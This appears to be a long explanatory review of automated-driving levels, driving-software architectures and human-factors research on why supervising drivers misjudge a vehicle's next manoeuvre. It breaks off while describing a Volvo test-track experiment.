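# Automated vehicles and their users: why drivers misjudge the next manoeuvre and how displays can show it

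## What the vehicle computes and what the driver must supervise

An automated vehicle uses cameras and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake itself, sometimes for a whole journey. In most of those that people can buy, someone in the driver's seat still has to watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. The driver does not move the controls but has to judge from second to second whether the car's next manoeuvre is safe. Drivers usually can't see which objects the car has detected or what path it has planned, so they guess what it will do. Carmakers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to improve these guesses with dashboard pictures, windscreen graphics, sounds and spoken reasons. Whether these methods work depends on what the driver has to supervise, which differs a good deal between kinds of vehicle.

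### Who has to watch the road

The car industry sorts automation by who does what. The current version of the standard scale, published by the engineering standards body SAE International in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself under all conditions. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most to the person in the driver's seat. According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that person is still driving at Level 2, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering, but is not driving at Level 3 or above while the automated feature is on.

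At Level 2, or partial automation, the vehicle steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system however much of the trip the software handles, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) points out. Tesla added "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. In Europe, it now sells the product as Tesla Assisted Driving because of German complaints, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The driver's duty to supervise has stayed the same under every name. Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a car that changes lanes without asking for confirmation, turns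 at junctions and negotiates roundabouts, while a cabin camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free. The manual also warns drivers never to predict when or where the car will stop or continue through an intersection. This is sensible advice against complacency, but nobody can follow it literally, because a driver with no expectation about the next manoeuvre could not recognise a wrong one until it was under way.

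At Level 3, conditional automation, the vehicle does the driving under set conditions, and the person no longer has to watch but must stay available. The rule in SAE's (2022) chart is "When the feature requests, you must drive." Resuming control in this way, by steering or braking, is called a takeover. The Chinese carmaker BAIC makes a Level 3 version of its Arcfox AlphaS. As People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports, Chinese authorities approved it in December 2025, and a pilot fleet has driven designated routes since January 2026, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. By mid-October the fleet had covered more than 150,000 km.

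Elsewhere, carmakers have pulled back from Level 3. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand, according to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that the 2026 S-Class would get an enhanced Level 2 system in the United States instead of an updated Level 3 one, while its engineers work on a faster Level 3 successor. Level 2, meanwhile, has become common. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had it by July 2026, according to a government figure reported by People's Daily Online. For now, drivers who supervise an automated car are nearly always supervising a Level 2 system.

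At Level 4 the vehicle still drives only under limited conditions, but it never requires a human to take over. Waymo's robotaxis operate at this level, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Passengers have nothing to supervise. They may wonder why the car has stopped in the middle of a street and may trust it less afterwards, but a wrong guess about the reason does not cause a crash.

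In SAE's standard, the level belongs to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at Level 3 on an expressway and Level 2 ten minutes later, and the driver has to know which. The human's role depends on the design of the system, whatever the human actually does. In SAE's own example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, just a negligent one. The standard therefore defines who should be watching, but not whether they are able to. A lawyer quoted by Osmonbekov makes this point about Tesla's marketing to older people, saying that the slow reactions, poor eyesight or failing memory that make someone want a car that drives itself also make them a poor backup for it.

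### A stopped van and a hidden pedestrian

A car with a Level 2 system on is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane street. Sixty metres ahead, a van has stopped at the kerb and juts into the car's lane. A pedestrian standing on the far side of the van may be about to cross.

The driver sees the back of the van, perhaps its hazard lights, the strip of lane left beside it and the oncoming lane, but not the pedestrian. An experienced driver may still suspect one, because people do step out from behind vans. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 48 drivers in a simulator a very similar scene, in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle visible from about 70 m away. They call the pedestrian an invisible hazard. The driver has to infer it from context, and so must predict earlier and search more widely than for a hazard in plain view.

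The car has four manoeuvres open to it:

- It can keep going, holding 50 km/h and squeezing past in its own lane. It reaches the van in 4.3 seconds.
- It can slow, say to 30 km/h, and pass with more time to react.
- It can stop behind the van. Halting 5 m short takes steady braking of about 1.8 m/s², which passengers would barely remark on.
- It can pull out, crossing towards the oncoming lane if that is clear, which leaves more room for anyone who steps out.

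A reasonable human might do any of the four, depending on the traffic and how the van looks. The choice matters a great deal for the pedestrian. Suppose they step out 20 m ahead of the car, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 13.9 m before the driver brakes and would need another 12.1 m to stop, a total of 26 m, so it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car stops in under 13 m, 7 m short of the pedestrian.

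Waiting also reduces the room left to react. A driver who expects the car to slow, and watches to see whether it does, travels 14 m every second.

### From sensor data to steering

How the car responds to the van depends on a series of computations. In the classic design, engineers build each one as a separate piece of software, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes what passes between them.

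Detection, which engineers usually call perception, comes first. It takes raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), often with a detailed map and a satellite position. It produces a description of the surroundings, with the class, position and speed of each object and the area of road that is free to drive on. The entry for the van might be "van, 60 m ahead, not moving". Another format is semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of the camera image as vehicle, pedestrian, road and so on. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) used it in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*.

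Forecasting takes that description and estimates where the other road users will go over the next several seconds. For a vehicle, the output is normally a path. For a pedestrian, it can be simpler. Colley and colleagues reasoned that a path along the pavement makes no difference to the car, so they used a neural network that estimates only whether the person intends to cross, and they displayed "unclear" as a third possibility. Planning then combines the detections and forecasts into a path and speed for the car itself, which make up its planned manoeuvre. The last layer, control, converts the path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

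When a van hides a pedestrian from the driver, the car may detect more than the driver sees or less, because its sensors sit in different places from the driver's eyes. A camera might catch part of the pedestrian past the edge of the van, so that both are on the car's list of detected objects, but more likely only the van is. The car might also have detected the pedestrian a moment earlier, then dropped them from the list after they walked out of view. Even a clear view doesn't guarantee detection. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not always detect pedestrians or react to them appropriately.

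Even when the vehicle correctly detects a stopped van, its forecast of what the van will do can lead to opposite manoeuvres. If the van is waiting in a queue, it will move off shortly and the sensible plan is to stop behind it, but if it is making a delivery, it will stay and the sensible plan is to go round. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian beyond the van, the forecasting step has no pedestrian to include. The later steps can then work perfectly and still plan a smooth path past the van at 50 km/h, because the data they receive show an empty street beyond it.

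Dividing the work like this lets engineers debug, improve or replace one part at a time. It also helps display designers, because the software produces intermediate results that a person can read, such as a box round a van, an arrow for where a cyclist will go, or a line for the car's own path. The drawback is that the parts can work poorly together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that engineers may tune detection to scores that have little to do with good driving, and that a forecasting module may produce futures the planner cannot use.

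### When one network does the whole job

In its pure form, an end-to-end model is one neural network that turns camera images (and sometimes other sensor data) into driving actions, with no hand-designed stages in between. The survey criticises how the term is now applied to many different designs, and argues that these designs share training organised around the final driving behaviour but keep plenty of internal structure.

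*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives examples from both ends of the range. One method, conditional imitation learning, maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command straight to an action, with no separate detection or forecasting step. Other methods also train the network on side tasks, such as detecting objects, estimating depth or forecasting which parts of the road other road users will occupy, partly so that engineers can interpret the result.

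Companies fall at different points on the same range. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla, Wayve and Waabi on the end-to-end side, with networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has an interest in that argument, but its own design falls in the middle of the range. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts train together and exchange learned numerical codes. The model also outputs explicit objects, forecasts of other road users and candidate paths, and separate software checks each path before the car follows it. Part of the model is meant for cases like the van. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's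 co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains why the car needs a fast module that breaks the scene into individual objects, giving the example of something appearing from behind a parked car.

In the classic chain, the box that the driver's display draws around the van can be the same box the planner uses. A pure end-to-end network may contain no such box. Its makers can train an extra output to draw one, but it is an open question whether the drawing matches what controls the steering. Tesla cautions that its on-screen picture may leave out things the system takes into account.

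### What a supervisor needs to know

A driver's mental model of the car is their idea of what it can do, how it chooses its manoeuvres and what it will do next. The model may come from the manual, a friend or two hundred uneventful trips. When the van comes into view, the driver uses the model to form an expectation, which is a guess about the car's next manoeuvre. "It always slows for parked vans" is an expectation, and it may have been true of every van so far.

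Good supervision also requires situation awareness, which Wang and colleagues, following the usual definition, divide into levels. At Level 1 the driver notices what is around, such as a stopped van. At Level 2 the driver understands what it means, for instance that the van blocks the view of the pavement. At Level 3 the driver projects what will happen next, such as someone stepping out. These levels are unrelated to SAE's. In an automated car, the driver must also project what the car itself will do, and a driver who is fully aware of the street can still be wrong about that.

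The driver's attention matters most in a silent failure, when the vehicle makes an error without giving a warning or asking the driver to take over. According to Wang and colleagues, the system keeps driving although its internal model no longer matches the road, so it misses a hazard, plans a path that conflicts with it, or both. No alarm sounds because the system has not detected the error. They think such failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures with a warning. They cite the fatal crashes of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as cases where a detection error led to a crash while the driver was unaware of the danger. Osmonbekov reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in 2025 after six reports of Teslas running red lights with Full Self-Driving on and hitting other cars. The regulator is examining, among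 other things, whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

Transparency is how far a user can tell what the vehicle has detected, what it forecasts and what it plans. Its aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the vehicle only as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. Colley and colleagues point out that people who trust too little leave a potentially life-saving technology unused, while people who trust too much stop monitoring it. Calibration is hard because reliability varies between situations. A system might handle stopped vans almost perfectly and hidden pedestrians badly, so a driver who relies on it heavily for both has calibrated trust with the vans but overtrust with the pedestrians.

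So the driver coming up to the van needs answers to three questions, and needs them while there is still road left to act on:

1. What has the car detected?
2. What does it forecast that the others will do?
3. What will it do itself?

The car's motion shows the driver only the last of these, and late. Suppose the driver feels the car begin to slow at 40 m. It may have detected the pedestrian, or it may have detected only the van, calculated that the gap is tight, and be about to speed up again as soon as its front is past the bumper. The braking feels the same in both cases, but the driver can safely leave the pedestrian to the car only in the first.

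## How drivers come to expect certain behaviour

When the car starts to slow 40 m short of the van, the driver has to decide whether to brake as well, and the decision depends mostly on what they already believe about the car. Those beliefs begin to form before the first drive. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) traces how they develop by combining data from four earlier studies. One surveyed about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, the United States and China about how they used the driver assistance in their own cars. In another, researchers in Gothenburg logged the use of 132 cars over seven months and interviewed 12 people who were new to Level 2. The other two took place on public roads, with 20 first-time users near San Francisco and 16 in Gothenburg. Both used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does some of the driving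 while the participant believes the car is doing it.

According to Novakazi, drivers organise what they know around three questions: when they can use the system, what the car does, and what they should do themselves. The answers affect each other. For example, someone who believes they may let go of the wheel will expect the car to handle more. Six factors shape the answers. Four come from the driver: preconceptions, previous experience, trust and a sense of how safe the system is. The other two come from the car as it drives: how it moves, and what it communicates through displays, sounds and vibrations.

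While using the system, the driver compares what the car does with what they expected. If the two match, the driver keeps the same mental model and becomes a little more confident in it. If the car does something unexpected, the driver may revise the model. This process can leave a wrong model in place for years. A driver who has passed two hundred parked vans without anyone stepping out from behind them may well feel that the car has dealt with hidden pedestrians.

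All six factors come from the three studies with interviews, which had 48 participants in total. Interviews are good for finding out which influences exist, but they can't show how much each one matters or whether changing one would change what drivers expect.

### What drivers bring with them

Drivers' most basic source of expectations is their own driving. They know what makes a road difficult for them and tend to assume that the same things make it difficult for the car. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, showed 96 British drivers clips of ordinary roads and asked whether it would be safe to switch on an automated driving system. Some clips showed worn or missing lane markings, although the system needed clear markings to work reliably. Before any training, nearly all the drivers said it would be safe, giving reasons such as good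 visibility, good weather and little traffic, which are sensible if a human is driving.

Drivers also underestimated the system. A companion paper, *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023), reports that untrained drivers often rejected the system on busy or built-up roads, although neither traffic volume nor nearby buildings limited what it could do.

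Experience with simpler automation carries over in the same way. A driver who can switch on adaptive cruise control almost anywhere may expect a more advanced system to be just as available. News coverage and conversations with friends also shape expectations, even among people who have never used such a system. One participant in Gothenburg looked forward to using the Level 3 mode in the city because they had read that it worked well there, although the mode was a prototype that existed only for the study.

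The regulators who objected to Tesla's product names assumed that a name affects what drivers expect. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, cite supporting research by Singer and colleagues, which found that both branding and instructional material influenced what drivers expected of a partial automation system. Instructions could correct a misleading name, but many owners don't read them. Merriman and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which 41 percent of 365 drivers had never opened their car's manual, and the rest had read about half of it on average.

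Novakazi follows Seppelt and Victor in separating the general model that people build from manuals and marketing from the applied model that they build by using the system. Even a driver who reads the whole manual gets only a general model. The manual can warn that the car may miss pedestrians, but the driver still has to judge whether it is likely to miss one behind a van on a particular street.

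### Which abilities and limits people assume

Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, asked 211 members of a German test-driver panel what a Level 3 car could do. Each person first read a short description, either SAE's technical chart or a plainer text from BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute. Over 90 percent expected the car to warn them early and to drive in stop-and-go traffic, and 85 percent expected it to change lanes by itself. About two-thirds thought it would manage motorway entries, junctions and roadworks (about half, according to the paper's conclusion). Most did not expect it to work in snow, in heavy rain or at high speed.

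Participants understood the basic division of labour between driver and car better than the details. Almost everyone knew that the car would ask them to take over if the system failed, but many wrongly believed that the system would switch itself on as soon as conditions allowed. The choice of description made no difference to the scores.

Metz and colleagues also described four products and asked people whether each one counted as Level 3. About 75 percent of answers were right for the two that did, but only 42 percent were right for a Level 2 motorway system. Most people therefore mistook a car they would have to watch constantly for one they could stop watching. The names probably added to the confusion, because the Level 2 product was called "Motorway Pilot" and the Level 3 products were called "Traffic Jam Pilot" and "City Pilot".

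People who were keen on new technology gave more correct answers. Metz and colleagues attribute this to experience with driver assistance, because the difference came mainly from questions about operating the system, such as whether the driver has to switch it on. The same people were also more likely to expect that they could set a Level 3 car to drive somewhat above the speed limit, as they can with cruise control. Experience with one system can therefore help drivers understand some aspects of the next one and mislead them about others. The panel members had signed up to test vehicles and probably knew more about driver assistance than the public does, so these results may overstate how well the public understands such systems.

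Survey answers may also differ from what people do. In Novakazi's four-country survey, drivers often reported using Level 1 and Level 2 systems in traffic, weather or road conditions that the makers had not designed them for.

### Learning from how the car moves

Once the car is moving, drivers judge what it understands by how it behaves. One of Novakazi's interviewees felt unsafe in curves because of the car's position in the lane, and wondered whether it could handle them. Another, in Gothenburg, praised a system for noticing a car that was joining the highway and slowing gently to let it in, "like a school example". This participant was comparing two systems, and if the one they praised was the Level 3 mode, a hidden human was driving.

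When a car handles one situation smoothly, drivers tend to assume it can handle others. Novakazi gives the hypothetical example of a system that keeps its distance from moving vehicles but cannot respond to stationary ones. A driver who has repeatedly watched it slow down behind other cars might expect it to stop at a red light as well, and crash. The same driver would also wrongly expect it to brake for the stopped van. Novakazi also found that the less people had to do themselves, the more capable they thought the system was. Drivers can therefore mistake a Level 2 car that rarely needs help for one that never needs it.

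The label "automated" might also change how people interpret a manoeuvre, whatever the vehicle does. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, tested this with people who met such a vehicle on the road instead of riding in it. Li's dissertation, *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025), describes the experiment in detail. Forty drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds approached a stretch of road where parked cars left room for only one vehicle, while another vehicle came the other way. Before each of 32 trials, an on-screen message identified the other vehicle as automated or manually driven. Participants believed the experimenter was driving the manual one from a second simulator behind a curtain, and the experimenter pressed the pedals to keep up the pretence. In fact,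 software controlled the vehicle in every trial, and it behaved the same way under both labels.

In half the trials, the oncoming vehicle braked to a stop to let the participant through. In the other half, it held its speed and went through first. Sometimes it also made its intention clearer by moving sideways, away from the centre of the road when it was giving way and towards it when it was not. After each trial, participants rated how safe they had felt, how well they understood the vehicle's behaviour and how much they trusted it.

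The label made no significant difference to any of the ratings, but the vehicle's movement had a large effect. Participants felt safer, understood the vehicle better and trusted it more when it gave way and moved aside than when it only braked. Li also reports that participants did not drive differently in response to the two labels.

The study suggests that when a vehicle's movements are clear, people judge it by those movements and pay little attention to its label. It does not show that people have no preconceptions about automated vehicles. Participants rated the vehicle after seeing what it did, when they no longer needed to guess, and over 32 trials they could learn that the label was uninformative. A driver who meets an automated vehicle also has much less reason to think about its limits than one who is relying on it.

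### Errors that a clearer display did not prevent

Preconceptions had a much stronger influence on the people inside the car in Gothenburg. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson analysed the drives of the 16 participants there. Each participant spent about 45 minutes in a modified Volvo on a city highway with an 80 km/h limit. The Level 2 mode was Volvo's Pilot Assist, which participants could use at any time. A human driver concealed in the back simulated the Level 3 mode, which was available only on certain stretches, for about eight minutes in each direction. All the participants owned a car with adaptive cruise control. They received information by email and then a detailed briefing in the car about what each mode could do and who was responsible.

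They also used two displays, one on the way out and one on the way back, in random order. In an earlier study, the older design had confused people about which mode was on and what they had to do. The team had designed the newer one to show more explicitly what the system could do and what the driver's job was at each moment.

The researchers counted 64 errors. In 37 cases, the driver did something the situation didn't call for, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available. In 25, the driver was confused about which mode was on or what it did. In the other two, the driver failed to take over when the car asked, because they put their hands back on the wheel without pressing the buttons that returned control.

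The newer display did not help much. Drivers made 19 of the 37 inappropriate actions with one display and 18 with the other. They were confused about the mode 10 times with the older display and 15 times with the newer one.

The researchers compared the video of each error with what the driver said aloud at the time and in an interview afterwards. They attributed 12 of the inappropriate actions to ideas picked up from the media and similar sources, 12 to experience with other cars, and 11 to trust in the system in situations it was not designed for. One participant said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere," despite having heard in the briefing that Level 3 worked only on certain roads.

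In 24 of the 25 cases, mode confusion arose because participants misunderstood what the system was for. Some kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road in Level 3, partly because they assumed that the law would hold them responsible whatever the car did. Others let go of the wheel in Level 2. Failing to supervise a Level 2 car can cause a crash, whereas supervising a Level 3 car unnecessarily is only less convenient for the driver.

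Novakazi and colleagues conclude that preconceptions are a major cause of misuse and that display design alone cannot fix it. The evidence is good for the inappropriate actions, since the researchers traced 35 of the 37 to something the driver had read, experienced or come to trust. It is weaker for mode confusion, because the modes themselves may have confused drivers, who had just met two similar modes in one car and switched both on from the steering wheel. Only five people accounted for all 37 inappropriate actions, so the even split between displays may mostly reflect their habits. The researchers also assigned each error to a single main cause, although they acknowledge that the causes overlap.

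The two displays mainly showed which mode was on and what the driver had to do. We therefore can't tell from the study whether drivers would make fewer mistakes if a display showed what the car had detected or planned to do.

### Teaching drivers the limits

If wrong beliefs cause errors, better instruction might prevent them. Merriman, Revell and Plant, at the University of Southampton, developed an online course to teach drivers when they can safely switch on an automated driving system. The system was imaginary and mostly Level 4. It worked best on fairly straight motorways at 50 to 70 mph, in dry weather and with clear lane markings. It was unreliable in heavy rain, roadworks, sharp bends and city streets.

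The online study included 48 pairs of drivers, matched on age, on how much control they felt they had over what happens to them on the road, and where possible on gender. Everyone read a nine-page owner's manual. One member of each pair also took the course, which explained the system's limits and then showed 20 video clips of real roads. After each clip, the driver decided whether it would be safe to switch on the system and received written feedback. Both groups took a test before and after. Each test used 20 new clips and gave one point for each correct yes or no.

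| Average result | Manual only | Manual and course |
|---|---|---|
| Test score before (out of 20) | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Test score after (out of 20) | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Gain in test score | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Change in trust score | −4.4 | −7.5 |

The difference in gains is very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. Trust fell in both groups, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

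The test has a weakness, however. Seventeen of the 20 clips in each test showed unsafe conditions, so a driver who answered "no" every time would score 17. Drivers who took the course averaged 17.8. The course had the same mix of clips, so it may partly have taught them to say no. Merriman and colleagues suspect that the course's focus on unsafe roads explains the fall in trust.

The drivers' written explanations suggest that they learned more than general caution. For the relevant clips, 39 of the 48 drivers who had taken the course correctly gave poor lane markings as a reason not to switch on the system, compared with 24 of those who had only read the manual.

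Merriman and colleagues then tested an expanded version of the course in a driving simulator with 45 drivers. Fifteen received no training, 15 read the manual and 15 took the course. The course now included the acronym RUDPA for the steps of switching on the system (recognise, understand, decide, prepare, act). In each of five motorway scenes, the car announced that automation was available and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to use it. Two scenes were safe, and the other three had potholes, debris or glare.

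Drivers who took the course and drivers who read the manual both made better decisions than drivers with no training. The course group did not decide better than the manual group, though they found the decisions easier and understood the system's limits better. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The manual readers also studied under unusually favourable conditions. They had 45 minutes, and if they finished early, a researcher reminded them how much time was left and told them to go back to the manual. Problems with the simulator software forced the team to drop two scenes, poor lane markings and sharp bends, that many drivers had found difficult in the online study.

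Both experiments were about whether to switch the system on. Neither taught drivers to anticipate its manoeuvres or tested whether they could. A driver on the street with the van would have learned from the course that this system shouldn't be on there at all. That is useful, but a driver whose system works on city streets would still have to guess what the car was about to do.

### Previewing an autopilot's choices

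*AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) used a small pilot study to directly measure drivers' guesses about what an autopilot would do. The paper proposed letting drivers see what a new autopilot would do before they let it control the car. The carmaker would train a second model to imitate the autopilot and describe its choices in everyday terms, such as "change to the left lane" instead of a steering angle. While a human drove, this copy would show what the autopilot would do in each situation, without controlling the car.

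For the pilot, the researchers built a simple autopilot in a driving simulator. It could only follow its lane or change lanes, and they made it change lanes aggressively. They wrote the rules for the copy by hand instead of training it, so that it matched the autopilot exactly. Ten people aged 18 to 30 each watched a three-minute video from the driver's seat, with different random traffic each time. Five believed that a researcher was driving and saw an arrow whenever the autopilot would have changed lanes. The other five watched the autopilot drive, with arrows for its lane changes.

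Everyone then watched eight new five-second scenes and marked the moment when the autopilot would be most likely to change lanes. The average error was 1.00 second for those who had seen the preview and 1.51 seconds for those who had watched the autopilot drive. The difference was statistically significant despite the small groups. The preview group was also slightly less confident.

These errors are large for such short scenes. If the lane changes came at random times, someone who always marked the middle of the scene would be off by 1.25 seconds on average. People may therefore have learned almost nothing about the autopilot's timing from watching it drive for three minutes, and only a little from the preview.

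Still, the result is interesting because most owners learn by watching the car drive. A preview could also let them find out safely what the autopilot would do in a situation it handles badly. However, the participants watched videos instead of driving. A real copy of the autopilot would also make its own mistakes, which would teach drivers to expect things the autopilot doesn't do.

### Whether the learning lasts

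Merriman and colleagues gave their online test after a five-minute break, and Shen and colleagues tested people straight after the video, so neither team measured how much participants remembered later. Merriman and colleagues recommend repeating their test after two weeks, a month and a year. Using a system for longer doesn't always improve drivers' understanding of it either, according to Novakazi and colleagues, who cite the seven-month study in Gothenburg.

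Software updates make the problem harder, because a driver who correctly remembers how the car used to behave can still misjudge what it will do next. For example, a car may always have slowed down for parked vans until an update makes it more willing to pull out around them. The car seems the same until it reaches the next van, so a driver with months of experience of the old behaviour has no reason to expect the change unless they have read the release notes. In an initial survey by Shen and colleagues, 59.1 percent of respondents said that they rarely or never read release notes, while 77.3 percent said that they would like a tool for previewing an autopilot before they bought or installed it.

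Novakazi and colleagues report a similar objection from critics of driver training, who accept that it may suit beginners but doubt it can help people whose cars keep changing through updates. Shen and colleagues designed AutoPreview partly for this situation, but their pilot involved only one version of one autopilot and did not test whether a preview can replace an expectation a driver already holds, which may be harder than creating a new one. The Southampton course would need new material whenever an update changed the system's limits, and drivers would have to take it again, whereas a display of the planned manoeuvre could change with the software.

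## Why drivers misjudge the next manoeuvre

A driver can misjudge the next manoeuvre in two ways. The car may not do something the driver was counting on, such as braking, or it may do something the driver had no reason to expect, such as braking on an empty road. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) treats both as kinds of "automation surprise", a term from research on pilots and their autopilots.

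In the stopped-van example, the driver expects the car to stop behind the van. A car planning a gentle stop would start braking immediately, 60 m from the van. If it doesn't, the driver can't tell whether it will brake later and harder or drive on. After two seconds without braking, the car is 32 m from the van, and stopping 5 m short now takes about 3.5 m/s², twice the original braking. Less than half a second later, a driver who needs one second to react can no longer stop short of the van, even by braking at 8 m/s². The driver therefore has about two and a half seconds to stop expecting the car to brake, even though it may have stopped behind every van before this one.

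Suppose the driver expects to roll past the van, but the car brakes sharply. The car may have detected a pedestrian's foot beyond the van's bumper, or its software may have misclassified a shadow as an obstacle. Pressing the accelerator to cancel the braking is right if it was a shadow but endangers the pedestrian if it was a foot. The driver faces the same problem if the car suddenly swings towards the oncoming lane, but reaches for the steering wheel instead.

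Unexpected actions by the car are usually less dangerous than failures to act. The driver feels an unexpected action at once but feels nothing when the car fails to act, and braking is often safe even when it is unnecessary.

### How late people recognise a manoeuvre

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with automation. In *The PREVENTION Challenge*, Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020) tested how well people predict the lane changes of ordinary cars. They showed 72 people 30 clips each, filmed through the windscreen of a car on motorways around Madrid. A red box marked one vehicle in each clip, and participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed it was going to change lane. The vehicle moved left in ten clips, moved right in ten and stayed in its lane in ten.

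On average, people pressed the key 1.2 seconds after the manoeuvre started, which the researchers defined as the moment when the indicator came on or the vehicle's path began to change. This was 1.7 seconds before the vehicle was halfway into the new lane. People reported a lane change in almost two of the ten clips without one, often because the vehicle had drifted slightly within its lane. They got fewer than one in ten of the real lane changes wrong. Those who pressed early made more mistakes than those who waited.

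Quintanar and colleagues conclude that people cannot systematically anticipate lane changes. This slightly overstates the result, because the 1.2 seconds include the time taken to react and press a key, and a fifth of the participants had no driving licence. The result is still a useful baseline for anyone who has to infer a manoeuvre from a vehicle's movement. At 50 km/h, a car travels 17 m in 1.2 seconds. Drivers supervising their own car can feel it move, which should help, but the participants knew to look only for lane changes, an advantage that supervising drivers lack.

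### Reasons the driver cannot see

Drivers can misjudge the next manoeuvre because the car may detect more or less than they see. The car may surprise a driver by braking for a pedestrian the driver hasn't seen, or the driver may expect it to brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

Even when the driver and the car have the same information, they can weigh it differently. Most drivers pass a parked van without thinking about its door. A car whose software forecasts a small chance that the door will open may slow down every time, and the driver will not see why.

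The car's route and built-in rules can also surprise drivers. The car might wait behind a van because its route turns into a side street just beyond, or because it won't cross a solid line that a human driver would readily cross. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, collected examples of surprises from 20 people who each rode a 17 km route near Eindhoven twice. The participants sat in the back and watched funny animal videos. A partition hid the human driver, a screen showed the road ahead, and the researchers asked the participants to imagine that the car was driving itself. The driver followed a script of lane changes, overtaking and a sudden slowdown near a speed camera.

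One passenger could not explain some harsh braking "because I didn't see any car in front". Another noticed that the car ahead was slow, expected to overtake it, and was surprised to stay behind. Knowing the route helped a passenger from the area, who expected a lane change because they knew the car was not going much further along that road.

A trained human was driving, so the surprises happened without any machine error, and the manoeuvres were probably reasonable. Dong and colleagues also found that passengers were often surprised when they were watching the road and had formed their own view of what the car should do. Passengers absorbed in the video sometimes missed a lane change. So paying attention doesn't remove surprises, and may make people notice more of them. But these passengers had nothing to supervise, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with a working steering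 wheel.

In *Breaking the cycle of frustration*, Revell, Richardson and colleagues recorded a surprise that led a driver to intervene. Six drivers in Britain used the Level 2 system of a Mercedes S-Class on public roads while saying their thoughts aloud. One was in the middle lane of a motorway, behind two cars and a lorry. When the car directly ahead moved out to overtake the lorry, he switched on his indicator, planning to do the same. The second car pulled out too, and as he waited for a gap, the Mercedes began to speed up. He braked in a panic, believing that otherwise "it would have ploughed into that lorry".

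Revell and colleagues attribute the fright to the driver's expectations. When the cars ahead changed lane, the gap to the next vehicle exceeded the car's standard setting, so the car accelerated to reduce it, as adaptive cruise control does. The dashboard correctly showed a vehicle ahead and the extra gap. The driver was thinking about overtaking and interpreted the acceleration as a failure. We can't know how late the Mercedes would have braked for the lorry, and on a busy motorway the driver's own sudden braking could have caused a crash.

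### What thirty reliable minutes do to a driver

Drivers who generalise from smooth driving can be badly wrong in an emergency. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on automated driving. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and a safety driver in the back.

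After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, which was either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The participant then had about three seconds, or 60 m, to respond. The object had also been visible for a few seconds before the car in front hid it. A driver who reacted within a second and braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped with about 17 m to spare, and steering round the object was also possible.

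The first experiment tested what drivers do with little instruction. The researchers told 30 participants that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, with their hands off the wheel. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds, and one participant was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. In this experiment the Volvo braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object, and only one participant had started to steer by then.

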